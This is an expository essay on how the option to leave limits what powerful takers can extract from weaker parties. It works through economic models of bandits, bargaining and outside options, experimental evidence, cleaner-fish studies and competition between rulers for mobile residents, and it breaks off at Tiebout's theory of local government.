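# How the Option to Leave Limits Predation When Powerful Agents Compete

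## Taking from people who cannot leave

The option to leave limits what a powerful agent can take from weaker ones. A ruler who taxes too heavily may lose his peasants to the next valley, and an employer who cheats his workers may lose them to the firm across the road. The strength of this protection depends on where people could go, what they would lose by leaving, and whether another powerful agent wants them to come.

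Suppose a farm worker lives in a cabin on his employer's land, several hours from the nearest town. Each month the employer holds back part of the agreed wage, and no court or union will make him pay it. The employer is the *taker*, the stronger party who can seize part of what another produces, and the worker is the *weaker party*. Whatever the employer keeps by superior power, beyond payment for the cabin and meals he provides, is *predation*. This differs from "predatory pricing" in competition law, which means selling below cost to ruin a rival. Quitting is *exit*. The worker's *outside option* is what he would have after quitting, such as a warehouse job in town, before subtracting the cost of getting there. If he could instead live off a family plot in the hills, where nobody would take any of his harvest, that outside option would be a *refuge*. His *exit cost* is everything he loses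 by leaving: the bus fare, some weeks' pay, the tools he cannot carry, his friends on the farm, and any punishment if the employer catches him on the road. The outside option and the exit cost determine the *exit limit*, the most the employer can hold back before quitting becomes the better choice.

The word "exit" in this sense comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, whose book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. They can leave, as customers do when they buy elsewhere, or they can use what Hirschman called *voice*, trying to change things from within by anything from grumbling to violent protest. Loyalty affects this choice, often by discouraging people from leaving. Hirschman began with customers, for whom leaving is usually easy. The farm worker's position is different, and the extreme case, in which he cannot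 leave at all, is the baseline for judging the value of exit.

### The jungle

Most economic theory starts from voluntary exchange. Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, built a model that starts from force and otherwise copies the textbook market as closely as possible. A set of people have access to a fixed stock of goods. Everyone knows who is stronger than whom, and the ranking has no ties. A stronger person can take anything from a weaker one without any loss to himself. A jungle equilibrium is a division of the goods in which nobody can make himself better off by taking from a weaker person or from the unclaimed goods.

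Such a division always exists and is easy to find. The strongest person takes the bundle he likes best from everything available, the second strongest takes the one he likes best from what remains, and so on down the ranking. Piccione and Rubinstein illustrate this with an example in which each person gets one house. If the two strongest both want the house by the river, the strongest gets it and the second takes his next choice. The weakest gets the last house left, whether or not he likes it.

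Piccione and Rubinstein assume that each person can consume only a limited amount, and nothing else in their model restrains the strong from taking from the weak. They say that without this assumption the strongest person would get everything and the model would be uninteresting. If 100 units of grain are available and the strongest person can use 60, the others share 40, but if he can use all 100, they get nothing.

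Under standard assumptions the outcome is also Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody could gain without somebody else losing. Economists often praise markets for their efficiency, and Rubinstein, in closing remarks he signed alone, used the jungle to show that efficiency is little evidence that a distribution is acceptable. The result weakens once people have to produce the goods. The strongest person may take whichever inputs suit him without considering what the second strongest could have made of them, and Piccione thought inefficiency would then be more common. Richter and Rubinstein (2024), in a chapter also titled *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, restate the model and its motive, which is that economic theory typically ignores people's use of power to seize assets and to make others act against their will.

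The jungle model also leaves out how the expectation of losing goods affects production, which is the important omission for the present question. The stock of goods stays the same even when the weak expect to lose it. Even in the version with production, Piccione and Rubinstein take as given the set of things the economy can make, and the victims' willingness to work plays no part.

### Roving and settled bandits

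Victims who expect to lose their harvest plant less, and the American economist Mancur Olson built a theory of government on that fact in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He had been reading about China in the 1920s, when warlords held much of the country. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, taxed his territory heavily and used his army to suppress bandits, including the large roving force of a man known as White Wolf. Most people in Feng's domain apparently preferred him to the roving bandits, which seemed odd to Olson because Feng stole from them continuously, while the bandits soon moved on.

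His explanation turns on what each kind of thief gains by leaving something behind. A roving bandit gains nothing, because he will not be there for the next harvest and some other bandit probably will. So he takes everything he can carry. Farmers learn to expect this and stop producing anything worth stealing, which leaves the bandits poor as well. A bandit who settles down and keeps all other thieves out is in another position: next year's harvest is his to tax. It pays him to take only part of it, at a rate his victims can predict, so that they have a reason to plant. (The economists Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas have disputed how peacefully such a monopoly could come about.)

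To see how large this restraint is, suppose that a group of producers would make 100 units a year if nobody took anything, and that output falls linearly with the tax rate t, to 100(1 − t). The taker's revenue is the rate times the output, 100t(1 − t). The producers keep the rest, 100(1 − t)².

| Tax rate | Output | Taker gets | Producers keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 25% | 75 | 18.75 | 56.25 |
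| 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 75% | 25 | 18.75 | 6.25 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revenue peaks at a rate of 50%, where its slope, 100 − 200t, is zero. The taker and the producers then get 25 each, and the other 50 units are never produced. A surprise raid on a full granary could take 100 once, but producers who expect such a raid every year produce nothing, as the bottom row of the table shows.

Both sides do better under a settled taker than in that bottom row, which is Olson's case for preferring Feng to White Wolf. But the taker gives no weight to the producers' welfare. He collects 18.75 at both 25% and 75%, so his income gives him no reason to prefer either rate, though the producers keep nine times as much at the lower one. He also raises the rate from 49% to 50%, where his revenue peaks, even though this adds only 0.01 to his revenue and costs the producers 1.01.

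The 50% figure depends on the assumption that output falls in a straight line as the rate rises. If output were instead 100(1 − t)ᵃ, where a larger *a* means that producers cut back more sharply, revenue would peak at a rate of 1/(1 + a). With a = 2, the best rate for the taker is one-third, which is also the figure in one of Olson's illustrations. With a = ½, it is two-thirds, and the producers keep about 19 units while the taker gets more than 38. As *a* approaches zero, the taker's best rate approaches 100%. People who will keep working whatever happens to them, perhaps because they have no other way to eat, get almost no protection from this mechanism.

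A settled taker also has a reason to spend on public goods, such as order, roads or flood defences. Martin McGuire and Olson worked out the mathematics in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule* (1996), and Azfar and McGuire restate the core of it in *The Natural Economic Advantage of Dictatorship over Democracy*. The autocrat chooses a tax rate T and an amount G of public goods to maximise T·Y − G, where output Y rises with G and falls with T. He raises the rate until a further increase would bring in no more revenue, which is the peak in the table. He spends on public goods until the last unit spent adds 1/T units to output, or two units at a rate of 50%. At that rate, he will pay 10 for a dyke that adds 25 to the harvest, because he collects 12.5 of the gain, but he will refuse to pay 10 for a dyke that adds 15, although the country as a whole would benefit.

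Olson called this stake in the territory's output an "encompassing interest", and because of it he rejected the phrase "predatory state". He compared the settled ruler to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle, and the roving bandit to a wolf. The difference matters to the people being ruled, but the settled ruler still preys on them in the sense used here. If he collects 25 and spends 5 of it on keeping order, he has still taken the remaining 20 by superior power. Olson himself wrote that autocrats impose tax rates far higher than their public goods require.

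The mechanism works only if the taker expects to stay in power for a long time. Olson pointed out that a ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it will yield that year. A ruler who expects to last a decade gains more by taxing an ox worth 10 at 2 a year than by confiscating it, but one who expects a coup within the year gains more by taking the ox. A ruler can promise not to confiscate, but no judge in his realm can enforce the promise, so his subjects invest less even when he is sincere. Olson thought this was why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life, and why dynasties might serve subjects better than the heirs' talents would suggest.

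It also depends on the taker wanting revenue. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that much of Olson's argument treats the settled bandit as roughly a profit-maximiser, and names Stalin and Mao as rulers who were not. This seems right, though Olson did allow for costly tastes. He noted that autocrats spend heavily on armies, prestige and conquest, but a ruler with those tastes still wants the largest possible revenue to pay for them. A ruler who wants obedience for its own sake, or who fears prosperous subjects, may be content to keep taking 75% and lose 6.25 a year. Nothing in the model would make him take less, so people who cannot leave depend on their taker caring about revenue.

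### Keeping the relationship alive

In the tax example, output returns if the rate is lowered the next year. Real damage often lasts. Starving farmers eat their seed corn, for example, and a state stripped of its revenue may lose the officials who collected it. Kirk (2025), in *Sustainable Exploitation Equilibria for Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, studies takers whose victims cannot leave and who can permanently destroy the relationship by taking too much.

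The game runs over many periods. At the start of each one, the exploiter observes the condition of the relationship, for instance how well a client state still functions, and decides how much to extract. The exploited party sees the amount extracted and chooses how much effort to make. Extraction and effort together determine the relationship's condition at the start of the next period. If the condition falls below a threshold, the relationship collapses permanently and the exploiter loses all later income from it.

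In Kirk's main example, a hegemon draws tribute or concessions from a client state, and the client decides how much effort to put into governing. The client increases its effort until the burden of a little more would equal the value it places on the resulting improvement in its future. Effort is the only thing the client controls, and the hegemon has to anticipate how much the client will choose.

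Kirk defines a sustainable exploitation equilibrium by three requirements. First, it must be viable, meaning that play never carries the relationship over the threshold. Second, no other viable equilibrium would leave one party better off and the other at least as well off, since the two could then agree to switch. Third, it must be the one the exploiter likes best among the equilibria that meet the first two requirements.

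The viability threshold goes beyond Olson's analysis. Suppose the producers in the tax example must keep at least 36 units a year for food, seed and fodder, and that a farm that falls short once is finished. At Olson's 50% they keep 25, so the taker has income for only one year. The highest rate that leaves them 36 is 40%, at which output is 60 and the taker gets 24. This is one unit less than he gets at 50%, but he can take it every year. If the producers could manage on 20, he would return to 50%. Kirk finds more generally that the exploiter extracts at his preferred level if the victims can survive it, and otherwise stops at the edge of collapse. An uncomfortable implication is that hardier victims can end up with less, since producers who need only 20 units keep 25 while those who need 36 keep 36.

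Whether the taker stops at the safe limit depends on how much he would lose in a collapse. Kirk's proof assumes that a safe level of extraction always exists and that every unsafe level carries at least some minimum probability of ruin. A large enough loss from ruin then outweighs anything the taker could gain by gambling. Suppose that seizing livestock on top of the tax would bring an extra 20 this year, with a one-in-ten chance of ruining the farms. The taker is better off holding back only if he would lose more than 200 from ruin. If he values each coming year at 0.9 of the year before it, a future income of 24 a year is worth 216 to him, and he holds back. If he values each year at 0.8 of the one before, that income is worth 96, and he takes the livestock. This is a harsher form of Olson's short-horizon problem, because the gamble can end the relationship for everyone.

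The third requirement also deserves some suspicion, because Kirk builds the exploiter's power to choose among the surviving equilibria into the definition instead of deriving it. That assumption is partly why the result is pessimistic. The paper is also theoretical. Kirk suggests how one might measure a client state's condition and the concessions it makes, but he does not test the model on any case.

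He briefly relaxes the assumption that nobody can leave. If the exploited party has an outside option of very small value, the equilibrium changes only slightly, and it approaches the no-exit result as that value goes to zero.

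## How the option to leave limits what can be taken

An outside option worth almost nothing barely restrains a taker. To see what a better one does, suppose that a farming family produces 100 units a year and that the lord of its valley takes T of them. In the hills above, where his riders never go, the family could clear a plot and live on 40 a year. Moving would cost it the orchard, the company of its neighbours and some weeks of hunger. Spread over the years ahead, these losses come to c a year. The family does better by staying as long as

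100 − T ≥ 40 − c

which means that T can be at most 60 + c. This is the exit limit. If moving is free, the lord can take 60 and the family keeps 40. If it costs 10, he can take 70 and the family keeps 30. Once c reaches 40, the hills offer no protection and he can take the whole harvest. The family never moves in any of these cases, so it never bears the cost of moving directly. It pays in tax instead, because each unit added to c lets the lord take one unit more.

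Some of what the lord takes above 60 can be payment for a service rather than predation. If he runs a mill that is worth 5 a year to the family, and the hills have no mill, he can take up to 65 + c before the family leaves, but 5 of that is payment for milling.

The family stays as long as the lord takes no more than the limit, so the number of people who leave is a poor measure of how well the option to leave protects them. If nobody leaves a valley, its lord may be taking 55 because he fears an exodus, or 95 because the passes are closed.

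The lord also has to guess how much he can demand before the family leaves, and he loses revenue if he guesses wrong. Suppose he thinks c is equally likely to be 10 or 20. If he demands 70, the family stays in either case and he gets 70. If he demands 80, the family stays only if c is 20, so he gets 40 on average. He does better by demanding 70, which leaves a family whose true cost is 20 with 30 instead of 20. That family therefore has good reason to keep him from learning its cost.

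### Why a little restraint is cheap

The harvest in this example is 100 whatever the lord takes, so giving up a unit leaves him with one unit less. Olson's settled bandit recovers some of what he gives up, because his subjects plant more when he taxes them less. In the earlier tax example, output was 100(1 − t) at a tax rate of t, and the taker did best at 50%, where he and the producers got 25 each.

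If the producers have a life elsewhere that is worth 36 to them after the cost of leaving, they will go unless they keep at least 36. The taker therefore has to stop at a rate of 40%, just as he did when they needed 36 to survive. He loses 1 unit and the producers gain 11. The other 10 units of their gain come from extra planting, which raises output from 50 to 60.

The loss is so small because two effects nearly cancel. When the taker cuts the rate from 50% to 40%, he loses a tenth of the 50 units the producers already grow, which is 5 units, but gains 40% of the 10 extra units they grow, which is 4, for a net loss of 1. When he cuts it again to 30%, he loses a tenth of 60 units and gains only 30% of another 10, for a further net loss of 3. At rate t, his revenue is 25 − 100(t − 0.5)², so the loss grows with the square of the distance from the peak, from 1 unit at ten percentage points to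 9 units at thirty.

| Life elsewhere is worth | Highest tax rate | Output | Taker gets | Producers keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or less | 50% | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| 36 | 40% | 60 | 24 | 36 |
| 49 | 30% | 70 | 21 | 49 |
| 64 | 20% | 80 | 16 | 64 |
| 81 | 10% | 90 | 9 | 81 |

An alternative worth less than 25 has no effect, because the taker already leaves the producers that much for his own reasons. For alternatives worth more than 25, the table also shows the most he would pay each year to close the road out. Closing it would raise his income by only 1 if the alternative is worth 36, which would not pay for many guards, but by 9 if the alternative is worth 64. A taker is therefore more likely to tolerate a modest alternative than a very good one, even though the very good one would help the producers more.

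Exit also matters more where Olson's mechanism is weak. When output was 100 times the square root of (1 − t), the taker's best rate was two-thirds, which left the producers only about 19. If the producers can leave for an alternative worth 36, the taker has to cut the rate to about 49%. The producers then gain almost 17, and the taker loses a little over 3.

### When the taker has to bargain

So far, the taker has set the terms and the weaker party has had to accept them or leave. The weaker party then keeps exactly what it would have if it left, so any improvement in that alternative increases what it keeps by the same amount.

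Some takers need more cooperation than this. A lord can seize grain from a barn, but he cannot easily force the only blacksmith in the valley to do good work. If the two disagree over terms, the ploughs stay broken and both lose by the delay. Ariel Rubinstein's *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982) gives the standard account of such a dispute, a model of alternating offers. One side proposes a division, and the other accepts it or makes a counter-proposal. This can go on forever, but the thing they are dividing loses value with every round.

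Suppose two sides are dividing 100 units, and each round of delay reduces the value of the units to both sides by 10%. Let x be the number of units the proposer can secure. The responder could refuse and become the proposer in the next round, which is worth 0.9x to her today, so she will accept no less than that now. The proposer keeps the rest, so x = 100 − 0.9x. This gives the proposer about 52.6 units and the responder about 47.4. If each round of delay reduces the value by only 1%, the shares are about 50.25 and 49.75, and they approach an even split as the rounds get shorter. Rubinstein proved that this is the only outcome in which neither side relies on a threat it would be unwilling to carry out. The two sides agree immediately because both can foresee how further bargaining would end.

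The even split depends on equal patience. If the smith is hungry and loses 10% with each round, while the lord loses only 1%, the lord gets almost 92 when he makes the first offer and the smith gets about 8. People who live close to subsistence usually find it harder to wait than the people who take from them, so the even split probably overstates the bargaining position of most weaker parties.

If the smith can leave for another life whenever he is considering an offer, that option changes the bargain only if it is worth more to him than the bargain would have yielded without it. Economists call this the outside option principle. Avner Shaked and John Sutton worked it out in *Involuntary Unemployment as a Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1984), where a firm can replace its worker with one of the unemployed, though not immediately. Ken Binmore, Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky gave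 a more general treatment in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986).

If the lord and the smith are equally patient and have 100 to divide, the smith gets 50. If the smith could leave for a life worth 40, the lord has no reason to offer him more, because leaving would mean giving up 50 for 40. If he could leave for a life worth 60, he would refuse 50, so the lord has to offer 60. The lord offers no more than that, since the smith would then gain nothing by leaving.

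Many people would expect the two to split the difference instead. The smith would then get the 60 he could get elsewhere plus half of the remaining 40, for a total of 80. In the table, the value of leaving is what the smith would have if he left, minus the cost of going.

| Value of leaving | Taker dictates | Outside option principle | Splitting the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
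| 20 | 20 | 50 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 50 | 70 |
| 60 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 80 | 80 | 80 | 90 |

Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky specified when splitting the difference is correct. It applies when the relationship might end against both parties' wishes before they agree, for instance if raiders could scatter the village. It also applies when the smith can earn the 60 during the dispute, perhaps by mending pots for travellers, because he then loses less by holding out. Similarly, a garden plot that feeds a worker during a strike can improve his terms even if he could not live on it permanently.

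Even a poor refuge helps the weaker party when the taker can dictate terms, since raising the refuge's value from 10 to 20 leaves that party with 10 more, but it doesn't help when the two already bargain on equal terms. The hungry smith's case lies between these. An option worth 40 lifts him from 8 to 40 when he cannot wait as long as the lord, but would have added nothing if he could.

### Tests in the laboratory

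Economists had often applied the split-the-difference rule to outside options. *An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested that rule against the strategic theory, in which the option matters only if the person would otherwise leave. Pairs of people took turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that shrank with delay, and one member of each pair could walk away with a fixed payment instead. Such a test can easily distinguish the two theories, whose predictions in the table above differ by 20 units both when leaving is worth 40 and when it is worth 60. The strategic theory predicted the agreements well compared with the split-the-difference rule.

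Later work gave the theory less support. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) combined the main variables from earlier experiments in a single design. It varied how fast the money lost value, whether people had outside options, how likely the bargaining was to end abruptly, and who moved first. The data largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and pairs often wasted some of the money at stake. People without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those who had one seemed to expect this.

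Even there, the theory was of some use, because behaviour tended to differ between treatments in the direction the equilibrium predicted. So the principle seems a better guide to what will happen when someone's alternative improves than to the exact share they will get. A lord who would have nothing if the smith left is in the position of the bargainer without an option. If he behaves like the people in the laboratory, he will sometimes demand too much and lose the smith, even though both would have preferred that the smith stay in the valley. Other experiments have found that talks fail more often when the option is valuable but still worth less than the sum to be divided. People are also drawn to equal division, sometimes even when it gives one of them less than they could have had by leaving.

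How much can be taken from someone also depends on when they can leave. In *Opting Out*, Sloof (2005) compared a "bazaar", where only the person responding to an offer can walk away, with a "high-tech market", where the proposer can also walk away after a refusal. Refusing normally lets the responder make the next offer. In the high-tech market it may end the talks, so the threat to delay is less effective and the first proposer should get much more. Sloof's results matched this prediction once he allowed for a significant number of people who disliked unequal outcomes. A smith who can leave as soon as the lord rejects his terms is in a stronger position than one who has to stay and hear a counteroffer.

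### When the threat to leave fails

The option to leave limits what can be taken only if the weaker party can reach an alternative that is better than staying, can go before the taker has seized everything, and the taker loses something when they go.

The alternative in the running example was a hill plot worth 40. If earlier refugees have cleared the good land, a family arriving now might get only 15 from what is left, and the exit limit rises from 60 + c to 85 + c. If snow closes the pass, the family has no alternative until spring, and a lord who knows this will collect in winter. The limit also depends on what the family believes about the alternative. A family that wrongly thinks nothing grows in the hills will put up with anything the lord demands, so he gains by spreading this false belief.

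Even a family that is free to leave and has somewhere good to go can lose everything if the lord arrives the day after the harvest. Suppose moving costs nothing. If the lord seizes all 100 units, the family leaves for the hills and he gets nothing from it again. If he takes only 60, he gets 60 every year. Taking 60 is better for him if he values each year's income at more than 0.4 of the previous year's, so a moderately patient lord will restrain himself even though the family could not have saved this year's grain. But if the family also owns animals worth 200 that it cannot move in time, seizing everything brings him 300, and he holds back only if he values each year's income at more than 0.8 of the previous year's. People therefore depend more on the taker's patience when they own more that they cannot carry away.

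People have some protection when they are taken from a little at a time, because the first loss warns them. A farm worker who is paid monthly can leave the first time his employer underpays him, having lost only part of a month's wage. If the employer pays only at the end of the season, the worker learns that he won't be paid after he has already lost the whole season's wages.

The taker's own loss is the easiest of the three to overlook. In the running example, an empty farm is worth nothing to the lord. If he could earn 80 a year by grazing sheep on it, he would prefer the sheep to a family that will pay at most 60. He may then demand 90 to make the family leave. Similarly, some landlords in the Scottish Highlands raised rents or evicted their tenants when sheep became more profitable. Leaving may still be the best choice for people in this position, but the threat of it does not restrain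 the taker.

A ruler who lives off oil is similarly indifferent, though less so. His wells produce the same income whether or not the villagers stay. If a village pays him 10 in tax and costs him 15 in policing and subsidies, he is 5 better off when it empties. Even if the village pays more than it costs, the loss may be too small relative to his oil income to change what he does. He can therefore persecute people whom a ruler dependent on taxes would have to keep.

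Being able to replace people who leave does not by itself change the limit on what can be taken. If another family would take over the farm the next day, the lord does not care whether the present one stays, but the new family could also go to the hills and will also refuse to hand over more than 60 + c. Replacement becomes dangerous when combined with bad timing. An employer who never pays the last month's wages and can fill a vacancy in a day gets a month of free work from each person who leaves and loses almost nothing when they go. He can keep doing this as long as there is a steady supply of newcomers who have not heard about him.

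### Cleaner fish and their clients

Biologists have studied the same problem on coral reefs, where there are no contracts, courts or customs to affect the result. The cleaner wrasse *Labroides dimidiatus* is a small fish that eats parasites and dead tissue off larger fish, known as its clients. A client holds still and spreads its fins while the wrasse cleans its skin, its gills and sometimes the inside of its mouth. The cleaner can also cheat by biting off healthy mucus and scales. Most clients eat plankton or algae and can't exploit the cleaner in return, but they can swim away.

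In *From parasitism to mutualism*, Johnstone and Bshary (2002) modeled whether the client's ability to swim away could be enough to limit cheating. The cleaner chooses the rate x at which it bites, and the client chooses how long to stay. Cleaning benefits both fish, at a declining rate as the parasites run out. After a time t, each has gained 1 − e^(−t/k) from cleaning, where a larger k means the benefits take longer to run out. Biting harms the client by x per unit of time and gives the cleaner g times as much, so g measures how tempting it is to cheat. The client leaves once biting harms it faster than cleaning helps it.

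If k is 1 and the client has full control over its departure, the client leaves at t = ln(1/x). A cleaner that bites harder gets more mucus per second, but the visit is shorter. Its best choice lies between not biting and biting so hard that the client leaves at once, just as the settled bandit's best tax rate lies between zero and 100%. That choice works out to x = e^−(1 + 1/g).

| Temptation to cheat (g) | Rate of biting | Length of visit | Client's gain | Cleaner's gain |
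|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 3 | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2 | 0.59 | 1.14 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.44 | 1.45 |

Each fish would gain 1 if the cleaner never bit and the client stayed until all the parasites were gone. At a temptation of 1, cheating gives the cleaner 0.14 more and the client 0.41 less. The client is still much better off than if it had stayed away, even though its only defence is to leave.

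That result depends on the client being free to leave. A cleaner may be able to chase a client or block its way, and Johnstone and Bshary found that biting increases as the cleaner gains control over the length of the visit. With enough control, the cleaner becomes a parasite, because the client loses more than it gains. If the cleaner's control increases further, the client eventually cannot leave at all, and nothing in the model limits the biting. They also predicted lighter biting and longer visits when both fish have more to gain from honest cleaning, which matched observations of cleaners with non-predatory clients.

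The early model covered a single visit. In *Mutualism, market effects and partner control* (2008), Johnstone and Bshary added the time each fish needs to find its next partner. In their model, a client leaves sooner, once staying brings it less than the average rate of gain it could expect from moving on. A cleaner bites less when clients are scarce, because if it drives one off it has a long wait for the next. If the temptation to bite is also small, it does best not to bite at all. When clients are plentiful, the cleaner can bite harder because it will soon find another client, and because the client would face a long search for another cleaner and so puts up with more.

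The most surprising result is that when cleaners are scarcer than clients, a cleaner may bite even if it gets no food from biting. The bite makes a half-cleaned client leave, which frees the cleaner to start on a new one with more parasites. Similarly, the Highland landlord raised the rent to clear the land of tenants.

Real reefs allow a comparison that is hard to arrange among people, between clients that can go to another cleaner and clients that can't. Each cleaner stays within a few cubic metres, called its cleaning station. Some client species roam over an area that includes several stations, while resident species have only one within reach. Bshary and Noë (2003), in *Biological Markets*, brought together the evidence on how cleaners treat roaming and resident clients, most of it from a reef at Ras Mohammed in Egypt.

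Cleaners serve roaming clients first. When a roaming client and a resident invited the same cleaner at the same moment, the cleaner went to the roaming one in 65 of 66 cases. Cleaners broke off from a resident to serve a roaming client 51 times and did the reverse once. Body size did not explain this preference, even though bigger fish tend to carry more parasites. The roaming client was the smaller fish in 21 of the simultaneous invitations and 12 of the switches.

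The cleaners had good reason to serve roaming clients quickly. Bshary and a colleague followed 13 long-nosed parrotfish, a roaming species, for up to two hours each. The median rate of returning to the same station for the next inspection was about 60% after a cleaner had inspected the parrotfish, and zero after a cleaner had ignored it in favour of another client. A resident that a cleaner ignores has to come back later, so the cleaner loses only a little time.

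Roaming clients might simply have offered better food, so experimenters at Lizard Island, on the Great Barrier Reef, replaced the clients with plastic plates. Two plates of different sizes carried equal amounts of mashed shrimp, and the experimenters used levers to make one behave like a roaming client and the other like a resident. Bshary and Noë count this laboratory work among the evidence that a client's choices affect how cleaners treat it. Johnstone and Bshary report a separate experiment, more relevant to predation, in which cleaners would eat food they liked less if eating their preferred food led to the removal of all the food.

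Clients that can visit other stations get to the front of the queue, but in the wild, being able to eat the cleaner appears to do more to keep a client from being bitten. About 15% of client species hunt fish of the cleaner's size, and Bshary and Noë found that cleaners cheat these species far less often than the rest, whether the predators roam between stations or are resident at one.

*Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making*, a recent paper on the same fish, describes how visitors with several stations to choose from typically swim away after a cleaner bites them, while residents typically chase the cleaner. This punishment may explain why residents fare better than a theory based on exit alone would predict. It also complicates using the cleaner wrasse to test that theory. Johnstone and Bshary suggested testing it on a related species, *Labroides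 bicolor*, which roams over large areas and has no fixed stations of the same kind.

The recent paper also considers how incentives change during a visit. As the parasites run out, the cleaner has less to eat without cheating and so has more reason to bite. But the client also has less to gain by staying, so a late bite is more likely to drive it away. Cheating should increase during the visit if the cleaner responds mainly to the shortage of parasites, and decrease if it responds mainly to the risk of losing the client. According to the paper's title, cooperation increases. Similarly, the hill family's position improves as it needs the valley less.

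Many animals that breed in groups can leave partners that take from them. In *How Threats Influence the Evolutionary Resolution of Within-Group Conflict*, Cant and Johnstone (2009) applied the outside option principle to a dominant and a subordinate animal that compete over how many of the group's young each will produce. This competition uses effort that could have gone into raising young. If the subordinate would do better by breeding elsewhere, the dominant has to compete just enough less to keep it, provided that the dominant still gains from its presence. If the subordinate would do worse elsewhere, its option to leave has no effect. The dominant's power to evict can restrain the subordinate in the same way. Cant and Johnstone expect these threats to matter least in productive groups of close relatives, where the outside alternatives are relatively poor and leaving would also hurt the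 kin left behind. Two experiments on group-breeding animals altered the opportunities to breed elsewhere and found no change in how the animals shared reproduction. This fits the prediction, but it would also fit if outside options never mattered. A stronger test would use unrelated animals that can easily find new partners, because the theory predicts that better alternatives should change how they share reproduction.

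## When rulers or employers compete for people who can move

Cleaner fish served clients first if those clients could visit another cleaner. Suppose the farming family could also move to the next valley, which a second lord rules. The family makes 100 a year in either valley, would still have 40 a year in the hills, and can move at no cost. Each lord spends 15 a year per family on guards, bridges and the upkeep of the mill. A lord without a rival takes 60, which leaves the family the same 40 it would have in the hills, and he keeps 45 after expenses.

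If the first lord asks for 60 and the second asks for 59, every family moves to the second valley, where the lord has 44 left from each after costs of 15. The first lord, now without families, does better by asking for 58, and the second responds with 57. Each lord gains by undercutting the other as long as the take stays above 15, because any family that brings in more than it costs is better than none. The undercutting stops at 15, since a lower take would not cover a lord's costs and a lord who asked for more would lose his families. The families now keep 85, against 40 when the hills were their only alternative. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the same process among firms in 1883, and economists call it Bertrand competition.

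The rival's offer has replaced the hills as the family's outside option, so the exit limit is 100 − 85 = 15. If the guards, bridges and mill are worth at least 15 to the family, what the lord takes is payment for them and no predation remains, even though both lords are as greedy as before.

How far the take falls depends on the closest rival's costs. If the second valley is hard to defend and each family there costs its lord 25, he would lose money by asking for less. The first lord can then take just under 25 and keep almost 10 after his own costs. Employers compete in the same way, but by raising wages instead of lowering taxes. If a farm worker produces 100 and his cabin and tools cost 15, two farms bidding for him will push his pay up to 85.

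### What undercutting requires

The option to leave protects families only if the two lords act independently. If the lords agree to hold the take at 60, families gain nothing by moving. Families must also be able to find out what each lord takes. A lord who cuts his take from 60 to 50 gives up 10 on every family he already has, and he attracts no new families if nobody in the next valley hears about the cut. Finally, families must lose nothing by moving, because a lord can take more than his rival by as much as a family would lose in the move.

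There must also be room for newcomers. Suppose that 100 families live in the two valleys and each valley can hold only 60. A lord who demands a take of 60 will still have the 40 families who cannot fit next door, and they bring him 40 × 45 = 1,800 after costs. If he undercuts his rival and fills his valley at a take of T, he gets 60 × (T − 15), which is less than 1,800 once T is below 45. He then does better to return to a take of 60, and the undercutting starts again. The take moves between 45 and 60 and never comes near 15. The economist Francis Edgeworth noticed this problem in the 1890s. It suggests that competition for people is strongest where there is empty land.

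A lord's promise has to be binding, because a lord who offers to take 15 might take 60 once the family has planted its crops. If the family can leave the next year, he can cheat it only once, so free movement partly makes up for the lack of a court to enforce the promise. Free movement protects a family less if it has planted an orchard that will take ten years to pay off.

Even when all these conditions hold, lords compete only for people who bring in more than they cost. Neither lord wants an old couple who make 10 a year and would cost him 15. In *Open Economy Public Finance*, Wildasin (2023) describes how English parishes, which had to support their own poor, faced this problem for centuries. From 1388 onwards, England passed a series of statutes to stop poor people from moving between places. The Act of Settlement of 1662 let harvest workers into another parish if they carried a certificate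 that their home parish would take them back.

### Rival offers in the laboratory

*Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo*, a 1991 paper by Alvin Roth and three colleagues, reports an experiment in which nine buyers competed to buy an object from one seller. The object was worth the same fixed sum to each buyer and nothing to the seller. Each buyer named a price, and the seller could accept or refuse the highest one. If he accepted, that buyer kept the difference between the object's value and the price, and the other eight got nothing. Theory predicts that the seller will get all or nearly all of the money, and in each of the four cities prices reached that level within a few rounds.

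The same researchers also ran a game with one proposer and one responder, in which the responder could only accept a division or leave both with nothing. The theory predicts that the proposer will keep almost everything, but by the final round the most common offers were between 40% and 50% of the sum, and responders often refused low ones. So people who would not accept a very unequal division in this game produced one when nine of them competed as buyers. A buyer who thinks an even split is fair can't achieve one by offering half, because someone else will offer more.

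Nine rivals are many more than the two lords in the example. Martin Dufwenberg and Uri Gneezy, in *Price Competition and Market Concentration* (2000), varied the number of competitors in a game where the lowest bid won. Bids fell towards the predicted minimum with three or four competitors but stayed well above it with two. In theory, two takers undercutting each other are enough to drive down what they take, but in practice a third may leave the people they take from much better off.

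### Governments as rivals for residents

The American economist Charles Tiebout applied the idea of competition for movers to local government in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures* (1956). Paul Samuelson had argued that governments cannot easily learn how much people value public goods, since each person has a reason to understate it and let others pay. Tiebout replied that people reveal what they want when they choose where to live. Families that value good schools move to towns with good schools and high taxes, while other families move somewhere cheaper.

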